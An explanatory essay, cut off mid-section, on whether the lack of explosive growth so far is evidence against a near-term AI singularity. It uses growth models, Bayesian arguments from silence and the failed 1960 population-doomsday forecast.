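# Does the absence of explosive growth so far count against a near-term singularity?

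## The argument and the kinds of growth it concerns

A technological singularity is a period in which technological or economic growth becomes many times faster than any growth seen before. Most versions of the idea centre on artificial intelligence, because machines that can do research would speed up the research that produces better machines. Whether such a period could begin soon is disputed. One argument against it, which requires no theory of intelligence, is that if growth on that scale were near, signs of it should already be visible in some set of figures, and none are.

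Written out, the absence argument runs:

1. If a singularity were due within N years, a given series of data would by now show a given pattern.
2. The series does not show the pattern.
3. So a singularity within N years is less likely than it would otherwise be.

Nobody can assess this argument until its blanks are filled in. Jones reports in *AI and Our Economic Future* that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. We could, for example, take US output as the series, growth clearly above 2 per cent as the pattern, and ten as N. The argument then has a modest conclusion, which is that a singularity in the next ten years is less likely by some amount. It doesn't cover later years. Despite this steady record, Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

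The argument can fail in four ways. The most obvious is that the expected growth would not show yet, either because gains take time to reach the statistics (a lag) or because little changes until some level is passed (a threshold). The computer scientist Ed Felten, a singularity sceptic, built a small model with a threshold in the fourth of a series of posts on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2018). An AI system and a human do the same task, such as recognising faces. The human error rate stays constant while the machine's falls exponentially, and the value of the work depends on how many answers are right. In an invented example, the human errs 8 per cent of the time, the machine starts at 64 per cent and halves its error rate every year, and people use whichever is better. The share of right answers stays at 92 per cent for three years, then rises to 96, 98 and 99 per cent over the next three.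 The value of the work is therefore flat at first, then jumps, and soon nearly levels off again.

The same example shows how a person can examine the wrong series, since the machine's error rate was halving on schedule the whole time. (Felten drew a sceptical moral of his own from the model. Most of the gain arrives shortly after the machine overtakes the human and then runs out, which is a long way from an explosion.)

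The critic may also have missed a pattern that is there, perhaps because the chart covers too few years. Or the evidence may be real but weak. Believers and sceptics both expected roughly ordinary growth in the first year of a ten-year window, so seeing it should not change either group's view very much.

### What people mean by a singularity

Premise 1 depends on what "singularity" means. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, several of which writers routinely mix. Three of the nine matter for the absence argument.

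The oldest kind is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good (1962) had already proposed teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, at which point he expected "an explosive development in science". He also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The failure of that forecast is evidence against his timing but much weaker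 evidence against the mechanism, because his definition doesn't require machines to be changing the world before one of them can outdo its designers.

In the strict mathematical sense, a quantity reaches a singularity when it becomes infinite at a finite date. Marcus Hutter uses this meaning in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where self-accelerating technology produces infinite progress in finite time. According to Sandberg's list, few, if any, find this plausible as a literal forecast, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure whether anyone working on the subject believes it. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the word, rejects it. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor is to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but high enough to make it hard to see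 past. Equations that reach infinity may still describe part of the path quite well before they stop applying.

Economists can do without either idea and name a growth rate instead. William Nordhaus, for example, used 20 per cent a year. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish three possibilities. AI might raise the growth rate once and permanently, as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to a little over 2 per cent. It might make the growth rate keep rising without limit, which they call a Type I growth explosion. Or the growth rate might rise fast enough for output to become infinite in finite time, a Type II explosion.

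These differences affect how strongly the absence of explosive growth counts against a near-term singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, complained that people mix together schools of thought whose strong claims contradict one another. Kurzweil's "accelerating change" school holds that technology follows smooth curves that can be used to predict arrival dates. That view implies a visible build-up, so the absence of one counts against it. Yudkowsky's own school, the intelligence explosion, expects a feedback loop to begin when technology can significantly improve on human intelligence, though "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway". A decade without a build-up beforehand is much weaker evidence against this view. Many writers combine the two. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) found acceleration, discontinuity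 and superintelligence in every careful account of a singularity by mid-century. Of these, only acceleration clearly implies visible signs in advance.

The newer term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI capability to AI progress, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or for AI development with no humans involved. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI laboratory and still disagree about whether it shows recursive self-improvement.

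### Four kinds of growth

Ord starts from a standard equation that covers most of the cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of capability (or technology, or output), dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly the current level feeds back into that speed. With r = 0, there is no feedback and A grows linearly, by the same amount every year. With r = 1, A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage every year. With r above 1, the percentage keeps rising and growth is hyperbolic, so A goes to infinity at a finite date.

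This equation leaves out growth that is super-exponential but not hyperbolic, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising but the quantity never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the table, every column starts at 100 and gains about 5 in the first year.

| Year | Linear: +5 a year | Exponential: 5% a year | Super-exponential: 5%, rising by half a point a year | Hyperbolic: infinite in year 20 |
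|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 128 | 134 | 133 |
| 10 | 150 | 163 | 201 | 200 |
| 15 | 175 | 208 | 339 | 400 |
| 19 | 195 | 253 | 558 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 265 | 638 | infinite |

After five years the hyperbola is only about 4 per cent above the plain exponential, a gap that noise in the data could easily hide. The last two columns are nearly identical for ten years, although only one of them will ever reach infinity. Ord illustrates the point with monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. A reader of the economic literature might take these for hyperbolic growth, but a series that continued in that way would never reach infinity. He concludes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation. Such measurements still provide limited evidence.

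Improvement reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. Ord retells a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the work of doubling computer speeds and itself runs on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. If each round instead takes some minimum time, because a chip factory needs building or a model needs training, then only finitely many rounds fit before any date and A stays finite, even if every round brings a huge gain. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, so he treats super-exponential growth without an infinity as the normal case. It is therefore easy to show that the infinity is impossible, but doing so doesn't rule out the fourth column of the table.

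Whether progress looks explosive also depends on the unit of measurement. Felten's favourite evidence against an explosion was computer chess. In the second post of the Princeton CITP series, he plotted the ratings of chess programs and found a nearly straight line over more than thirty years, although the hardware and the algorithms had both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, a smarter designer makes only slightly faster progress, so there is no explosion. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) records readers' objection that linear gains in rating are really exponential gains in quality.

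The readers had a point. On the Elo scale, which chess uses, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Another 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs improve linearly in Elo and exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. He doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one. Super-exponential growth can likewise disappear when someone takes logarithms. Growth towards infinity can't, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. Anyone who reports that acceleration is missing therefore has to say which units they are using and why.

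### Exponential growth never takes off

A common form of the absence argument is that the curve has not "taken off" yet. Kurzweil encouraged this language by placing the present near the "knee of the curve", beyond which growth becomes explosive. But exponential curves do not have knees, as the blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) objected. The position of the apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph.

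The 5 per cent column shows why, because a quantity growing at that rate doubles about every fourteen years. On a chart covering fifty years, the curve therefore climbs through the upper half in the last fourteen, and seems to bend a little before the end. If the chart is extended to a hundred years, the curve still climbs through the upper half in the last fourteen, and the place where it seemed to bend before is now in the flat part on the left. Kevin Kelly wrote on his site The Technium that the moment at which an exponential seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now".

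The knee of a growth curve can be meaningful if the curve has a ceiling. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, holds that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which eventually flattens, and that the knee, where growth begins to look explosive, comes no later than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling. But finding the knee requires knowing where the ceiling is, and nobody knows that for AI.

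So whether growth appears to have taken off is not evidence for or against a forecast of steady exponential growth. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so exponential growth at any rate is a straight line. The relevant evidence on such a chart is a change of slope.

### Which growth the argument has to be about

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which opens Felten's series at Princeton's CITP, points out that exponential growth is ordinary, a point both sides of the dispute could use. A savings account at 1 per cent grows exponentially, doubling in about 70 years, but nobody expects it to produce explosive wealth. An economy growing at 3 per cent doubles in about 23 years. Under Moore's Law, a rule of thumb, computing power has doubled about every 18 months, or grown about 60 per cent a year, for a roughly ten-billion-fold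 increase over fifty years. Felten grants that this was a big deal but says it did not fundamentally change human existence. Jones similarly notes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

Exponential growth in AI is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a singularity, and a sceptic who correctly says that we see only exponential growth has not yet given a reason to doubt one. The absence argument applies only if the forecast is of growth we don't already see, such as an exponential much faster than the present one or a growth rate that keeps rising.

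Felten thought he could dismiss the rising rate because virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments that this seemed mistaken. World output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but over the last ten thousand years the growth of almost every measure of human output has sped up. Population, for example, once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano asked whether there is room left to reach 10 per cent a year, or 100 per cent, since most people would count a large enough increase as a singularity. He did not claim that growth rates can rise for ever.

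The two forecasts imply different signs. A rising growth rate should bend the line upwards on a logarithmic chart, though perhaps too slightly at first for anyone to notice. A switch to a much faster exponential could leave the line straight until the switch begins. Both kinds of growth can also occur in one process. Ord sketches a path on which AI capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then speeds up as machines take over more of the work, and then settles into a much faster exponential before it levels off. Data from the first stretch alone would show no acceleration. He also thinks the danger does not depend on an unusual growth curve, because if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

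## When a missing observation is evidence

The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized, is false if taken literally, so it does not refute the absence argument on its own. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the maxim is defensible only as the looser claim that a missing observation is usually not much evidence. How strong the evidence is in a given case depends on how likely the observation was to turn up.

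### How much a missing sign counts

Let H be the hypothesis that a singularity will begin within ten years, and E the sign, such as growth clearly above its old trend. Before anyone looks at the data, the probability of H is a weighted average of the probabilities it would have after each possible result (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

P(H) is a weighted average of P(H | E) and P(H | not E), so if P(H | E) is higher than P(H), then P(H | not E) must be lower.

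If seeing a sign would be evidence for a hypothesis, not seeing it is evidence against that hypothesis, unless the sign was certain to appear or certain not to. Anyone who would have taken a jump in growth as evidence for a near-term singularity therefore has to take the lack of a jump as evidence against one, though that evidence may be very slight.

To find out how slight, it is easiest to work with odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

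odds after silence = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Sensitivity is the probability that we would have observed the sign by now if H were true, and the false-alarm rate is the same probability if H were false. The fraction divides the chance of seeing nothing if H is true by the chance of seeing nothing if H is false, which makes it the likelihood ratio of silence. The table assumes a starting probability of 20 per cent for H and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

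| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability after silence | Probability if the sign had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.6% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.737 | 15.6% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the sign's absence nearly settles the question. Sagan's maxim fits only the middle row, where the sign had just a 30 per cent chance of appearing. Its appearance would have tripled the probability, but its absence lowers it by less than five percentage points. So a sign's absence can be weak evidence even when its presence would have been strong evidence.

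The false-alarm rate matters much less when the sign is absent than when it appears. If we raise it from 5 to 50 per cent in the first row, the probability after silence rises only from 2.6 to 4.8 per cent, while the probability after seeing the sign falls from 82 to 31 per cent. So an alarm that often goes off without a fire can still be informative when it stays quiet, provided it would almost certainly have gone off in a real fire.

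Reasoning from what nobody has found is called the argument from ignorance, and logic textbooks since John Locke have usually classed it as a fallacy. A typical bad example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But the argument that a drug is safe because extensive tests found no harm has the same form. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir later reported experimental evidence for this account. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended it to other supposed fallacies, arguing that their strength also varies with their content. If they are right, nobody can accept or reject the argument from the absence of explosive growth by its form alone, and the dispute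 has to be about the numbers that go into it.

A clinical trial provides a real example of the bottom row. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between treatments. One trial compared a drug, octreotide, with sclerotherapy (injections that seal a vein) in patients with bleeding veins. A calculation suggested that it needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Yet if the difference they cared about was real, they had only a 5 per cent chance of getting a significant result. Under the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also produces a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1,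 so the lack of a significant result was no evidence on whether that difference existed.

Statisticians call the sensitivity of a trial its power, and low power was common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without a significant result in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30 per cent were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference between treatments.

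They recommended asking how large an effect the data still allow. The octreotide trial allowed a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. In a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) made the same complaint about a study in which removing the adenoids was judged ineffective against ear infections, although the results were compatible with an 18-point cut in the risk. The equivalent for growth data would be to replace "there is no significant acceleration" with a figure for the largest acceleration that could have gone undetected.

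### Whether we would have seen it by now

The formula's result depends mostly on the sensitivity, which people are often bad at judging. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly in two decades. The friend said he would have heard about it by now if it were true. The same reasoning is sound for a fan who has heard nothing about the sale of a team's star player, because the press would report such a sale at once. It failed for poverty because newspapers had covered the decline relatively little.

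The philosopher Goldberg also uses "coverage" for the condition that the friend's reasoning didn't meet. According to Wallach's (2019) summary in *Inference from absence*, a person may reason from silence only if they are in a position to say that they would have had good evidence by now if the thing were true. This requires that somebody is looking with methods that could find the thing, that they have had time to find and report it, and that any report would reach the person reasoning.

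Historians have long argued about when a missing observation is evidence, because they often want to infer that something did not happen from the fact that no source mentions it. In 1966, John Lange collected three preconditions for such an argument from silence, which Duncan (2012) sets out in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*. A surviving document must not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Few documents meet all three conditions, and Lange did not want to reject every argument that falls short, so he called for a probabilistic version.

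The sensitivity of an argument from silence is the probability that we would have a record of an event if it had happened. In 2014, Timothy McGrew broke this into three steps, as Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. They are the probability that the author would have noticed the event, the probability that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and the probability that the record would have survived and come to historians' attention if he made one. The sensitivity is the product of the three. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and the lack of a record raises someone's confidence that the event did not happen from 50 to 79 per cent. If each is 0.67, the product is 0.30, and their confidence stays below 60 per cent.

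Arguments from silence are weaker when they depend on more steps. Milstead examines a Victorian argument by Walter Cassels, who held that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read Papias and does not mention that he knew them. This argument involves two authors and six steps. Even with a generous probability of 0.95 for each step, the silence only raises a person's confidence in Cassels's conclusion from 50 to 79 per cent, and at 0.6 it barely changes it.

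We can break up a forecast about growth in the same way. For a nearby singularity to show up in this particular series, the early gains must already exist, they must affect the series, and the change must stand out from the ordinary ups and downs. If each step has a two-thirds chance given the steps before it, the sensitivity is 0.3, as in the middle row of the table. A sensitivity of 0.9, as in the top row, requires each step to be between 96 and 97 per cent likely. A critic can therefore consider every step "probable" and still have a weak argument.

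Archaeologists are in a better position than most historians, and Wallach tries to explain why they accept arguments from absence so readily. People who live in one place for a generation leave a lot of rubbish, much of it stone and pottery that lasts. In Wallach's illustration, an excavation finds traces of a period 80 per cent of the time if people lived at the site then, and about 8 per cent of the time if they did not, because stray objects get mixed in from elsewhere. Finding nothing then divides the odds of habitation by 4.6. A survey of the surface on foot might detect traces of habitation only 20 per cent of the time, so finding nothing divides the odds by about 1.2. For the rare intermediate fossils that interested Sober, the figure is about 1.1.

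Scholars generally took Et-Tell to be Ai, the city that Joshua destroys in the Bible. Excavators there in the 1930s found remains from earlier and later periods but almost none from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This convinced many scholars that the battle never took place, and a larger dig thirty years later found the same gap. They kept this view despite a few stray sherds. The suggestion that erosion or later builders had removed the remains did not persuade them either, because nobody had independent evidence that this had happened.

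Finding no early human traces at a site can be strong evidence about that site but weak evidence about the whole continent. For many years, site after site in the Americas yielded no human traces older than about 13,500 years, which supported the view that people first arrived around then. Later finds at other sites have strongly challenged that view. Similarly, a flat series for US output is evidence about changes that would have affected US output. A critic needs a further argument to draw conclusions about AI research or another country.

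A sign can also appear but be smaller than the hypothesis predicts. Hahn co-wrote a study of "damned by faint praise", the effect in which mild praise lowers the reader's opinion. A reference that describes a candidate only as punctual and polite is favourable, but an employer who expected to hear about ability will notice the omission. Likewise, a small rise in growth might look like a first sign of a singularity, but it would count against a hypothesis that predicted a large rise by now.

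### Gradual and sudden approaches

So far each hypothesis has had a single sensitivity, but most real hypotheses cover several possibilities with different sensitivities. Wallach notes that nomads, who carry little and move often, are hard to detect by ordinary archaeology. A dig that finds nothing makes it unlikely that a village stood there but hardly changes the probability that nomads camped there.

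Suppose the 20 per cent probability of a singularity within ten years is made up of 12 per cent for a gradual approach and 8 per cent for a sudden one, which a threshold could cause, for instance. The sensitivity is 0.9 if the approach is gradual and 0.05 if it is sudden. The false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, and the second look is independent of the first given the kind of approach.

| | Before looking | After one silent look | After two silent looks |
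|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual approach | 12% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Sudden approach | 8% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| Singularity within ten years | 20% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| No singularity within ten years | 80% | 89.6% | 90.8% |

The first look that finds nothing roughly halves the total probability, and about 86 per cent of what remains belongs to the sudden version. The second lowers the total by little more than a percentage point, because the gradual version has little probability left to lose. Even a hundred more looks of the same kind would not bring the total below 9.1 per cent, so a sceptic who wants a lower figure needs an argument against the sudden version itself.

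Believers can also misuse the table. After the first look, the gradual version has lost 10.6 points, of which 9.6 have gone to "no singularity" and only one to the sudden version, so a believer can't keep the full 20 per cent by saying that the singularity was always going to be sudden. Treating the silence as a warning would be a worse mistake. Silence supports a plot only if it is more probable with a plot than without one. In 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested that they were holding back for a coordinated attack. In our example, even a hypothesis that predicts perfect silence gains almost nothing from it, because silence was already 95 per cent likely if no singularity was coming.

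The table also shows why two silent looks lower the probability less than two independent pieces of evidence would. The initial sensitivity, averaged over the two versions, was 0.56. Using that figure for both looks would bring the probability down to 5.1 per cent, but the correct answer is 9.2 per cent. The first silence makes the sudden version the more likely of the two, and if that version is true, the next look will probably be silent as well.

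Economic series are related more directly. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so when output is flat, productivity tends to be flat too. If firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, that one delay can hide the gains in output, productivity and profits together. Different tests of AI capability often involve the same few models. The blog post *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* uses the chain rule of probability for such cases, where several ancient sources all fail to mention an event. It assigns each silence after the first a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

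Whether two series are independent can change the answer a good deal. In the simple case, with a prior of 20 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.9, finding no sign in one series lowers the probability to 2.6 per cent. Finding none in a second, independent series would lower it to 0.3 per cent. But if whatever hid the sign in the first series has an even chance of hiding it in the second, the probability falls only to 1.4 per cent, about five times as high. If the second series repeats the first in another form, the probability stays at 2.6 per cent.

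Counting failures to find a sign can also mislead when the observations are independent, if each one is weak. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a statistically significant effect. When researchers pooled the data, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. With a dozen short, noisy series, it is therefore better to combine the measurements where possible before asking whether a sign is missing.

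### Conditions for a sound absence argument

An obvious complaint about all these calculations is that somebody made up the sensitivities. Lange already doubted that historians could find objective probabilities for an event that may be the only one of its kind. Duncan illustrates the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who infers that a horse thief was someone the dog knew because the dog did not bark. The dog might have been asleep, drugged or given food, and Holmes does not check. Duncan thinks that Watson and the police accept the inference because Holmes is the one making it. He also points out that someone has to supply Bayes' theorem with numbers before it can produce a result.

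Wallach reports a related view from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a missing observation is typically not *objective* evidence because its weight depends on background assumptions that competent people judge differently. In a dig, those assumptions are few and widely shared, but for the fossil record there are many, and scientists disagree about them.

Forecasts of a singularity are much more like the fossil case. Nobody has a collection of past singularities from which to measure how often growth picked up ten years ahead, so the sensitivity has to come from a model of growth, and the choice of model is a large part of the disagreement. In the first table, given the same absence of acceleration, a critic who assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 arrives at a 2.6 per cent probability of a near-term singularity, while a believer who assumes 0.3 arrives at 15.6 per cent. Neither has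 reasoned badly, but the calculation shows that the sensitivity is what they need to argue about. Trying the highest and lowest defensible figures, as Milstead does, shows how much the result depends on it.

Taken together, this literature suggests that an absence argument is strong when it meets these conditions:

- The hypothesis has a date and the expected sign has a size, and the critic fixed both before checking the data.
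- Every step from the hypothesis to the observation is very likely, including the time the effect needs to appear.
- The sign would be clearly less likely if the hypothesis were false.
- The search covered the places where the sign would be, and the conclusion stays within them.
- Nobody has independent evidence for something that would hide the sign, such as a measured lag.
- The critic assesses gradual and sudden versions separately, and counts each further silence only for what it adds to the earlier ones.

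An argument that falls short on one of these conditions may still have some force. The second condition matters most, because low sensitivity limits how strong the argument can be, however well it meets the others.

### "It has not happened yet"

The simpler observation that there has been no singularity so far, which people sometimes offer as an absence argument, is not evidence of how near one is, because everyone who lives before a singularity can make it, whether the event is a day or a thousand years away. Sober discusses such cases as selection effects and gives fishing as an example. If the holes in a net let every small fish through, a catch of large fish is no evidence that the lake has no small ones. Similarly, asking only people who live before a singularity whether one has occurred will always get the answer no.

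The passing of time still affects a forecast, because it rules out the dates that have gone by. A forecaster might give a singularity a 20 per cent chance of beginning in each of the next three decades, and a 40 per cent chance of beginning later or never. If ten years pass without one, she drops the first decade and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add to 100 per cent. She might also check for precursors at the end of those ten years and find none. She thinks the probability that a precursor would have been visible by then is 0.9 if the singularity is due in the second decade, 0.3 if it is due in the third, and 0.05 otherwise.

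| Singularity begins in | Original forecast | After ten years without one | The same, with precursors also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Second decade | 20% | 25% | 3.7% |
| Third decade | 20% | 25% | 25.9% |
| Later or never | 40% | 50% | 70.4% |

The two observations move the near-term probability in opposite directions. The forecaster initially gave the first decade a 20 per cent chance. After that decade passes without the event, she gives the next one 25 per cent, because ruling out the first makes each remaining possibility more likely. The missing precursors then cut that figure to below 4 per cent and move most of the difference to "later or never". The probability for the third decade hardly changes, since signs of an event that far off would probably not be visible yet.

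Years without a singularity can also count against a near date by lowering confidence in the theory that predicts one. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a theory that gives a singularity a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year and another that gives it a 0.5 per cent chance. Ten years without one have a probability of about 60 per cent on the first theory and 95 per cent on the second, so confidence in the first drops from 50 to 39 per cent, and the estimated chance for the coming year drops from about 2.8 to 2.2 per cent. The update is modest because even the first theory made ten such years more likely than not. It also assumes that people would have been there to notice a singularity. If a singularity would have killed everyone, anyone alive to check would find that it had not happened, however high the risk had been, and philosophers dispute what survivors may infer from that.

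The absence of precursors can count against a near-term singularity much more than the mere passage of time without one, but only for forecasters who expected precursors. If our forecaster had expected a sudden approach, with a 5 per cent chance of a visible sign whatever the date, the last column of the table would be identical to the one before it, and she would still put the probability of a singularity in the next ten years at 25 per cent.

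## Growth that speeds up gradually, and how soon it would be noticed

How much the absence of acceleration counts against a near-term singularity depends on how much acceleration there should have been by now. For a gradual approach, we can calculate this from the usual model, hyperbolic growth (dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1), which implies a specific growth rate for every year before the singularity.

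### The growth rate before an infinity

Let g be the growth rate of A. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives g = kA^(r − 1), so a 1 per cent rise in A raises g by about r − 1 per cent. Since A is itself rising at the rate g, the growth rate changes at the speed

dg/dt = (r − 1)g²

This means that 1/g falls by r − 1 every year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite, and we call that date t*. Counting back from t* gives

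g = 1 / ((r − 1)(t* − t))

The constant k has dropped out. Only the feedback strength r and the number of years left matter.

| Years before the infinity | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Stronger feedback gives less warning. Doubling A doubles the growth rate if r is 2 but quadruples it if r is 3, so growth can still be modest quite close to the infinity. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. The first such year begins a little over four years before the infinity if r is 2, and about two and a half years before it if r is 3.

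Someone who knows g and r can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the number of years left, which is 1/((r − 1)g). Kendiukhov (2020) derives an equivalent expression in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use it in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* as an upper limit on the time left when improvement is at least as fast as the equation requires.

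Suppose an economy is growing at 3 per cent a year along a hyperbola. Its output would become infinite in 33 years if r = 2, and in 17 years if r = 3. A forecast that this will happen in ten years with r = 2 is already wrong, because growth would have to be 10 per cent now. But a ten-year forecast with r at about 4.3 is consistent with 3 per cent growth today. Growth would then reach 6 per cent five years before the forecast date and 10 per cent three years before it. The current growth rate can't refute that forecast, so a critic needs separate evidence about the strength of the feedback.

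Growth also speeds up very slowly at first. If it is 3 per cent this year and r = 2, it should be 3.1 per cent next year.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was of world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that humans might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so more people could mean better living conditions and faster growth. They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that a hyperbola with r of about 2 missed the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years.

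The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Nautilus, *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). But the curve was also a serious prediction that the growth rate in any year would be 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Growth on the fitted curve | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 1.4% (1961) |
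| 1963 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1970 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 1.2% (average for 2000–2020) |
| 2020 | 14% | below 1% |

The recorded figures up to 1970 are World Bank estimates from FRED's *Population Growth for World*. The average for 2000 to 2020 is from the Jamaica Observer's *Number of people reaching age 100 years never greater*. The 2020 figure is from Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*.

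A check in 1970 would have shown growth ahead of the forecast. According to a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, reported in Nautilus, the hyperbola did better than conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. But growth had peaked in 1963. By 1980 the curve required growth of 2.1 per cent, as much as at the peak, and then a new record every year, while actual growth was falling.

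The total population fell behind the curve only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). It had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s, and it took years of slower growth to erase that lead. The growth rate is therefore a better check for missing acceleration, because the total can keep up with the curve for more than a decade after its growth rate has fallen behind.

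There was good evidence against the forecast in the 1980s, and by 2000 it had been refuted, a quarter of a century before the predicted date. Even if the curve reached infinity eleven years later than predicted, which is twice the stated margin, it would require growth of 2.6 per cent in 2000, about double the actual rate. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the world had about 8.3 billion people by October 2026.

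In this case, the absence of faster growth was good evidence against the forecast, which had a date and specified how fast the population should grow each year. Faster growth would also have shown up in the statistics without delay, since a baby adds to the population at birth. If the curve had been right, a growth rate of 1.2 per cent in 2000 would have been practically impossible.

The argument refuted one curve but not the idea that growth can accelerate. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential and very slow, gradually became super-exponential, and from around 1700 followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. That hyperbola would have required 10 per cent growth in 2020, so it too no longer fit the population by then. But the early data also give sceptics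 reason for caution, because slow exponential growth lasted for thousands of years before the growth rate began to rise.

Birchenall argues that extrapolation can also overestimate growth. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

The curve depended on a feedback loop in which more people produced better technology, which in turn supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies had fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the end of rising output growth in the twentieth century to this slowdown in population growth. They argue that AI able to replace human labour could restore the feedback, because an economy can build more AI workers by investing in them. If they are right, the failed population forecast is weak evidence about growth after such AI exists.

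### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano expected a gradual approach, and in 2018 he made a prediction that anyone can check: world output would complete a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would certainly be noticed.

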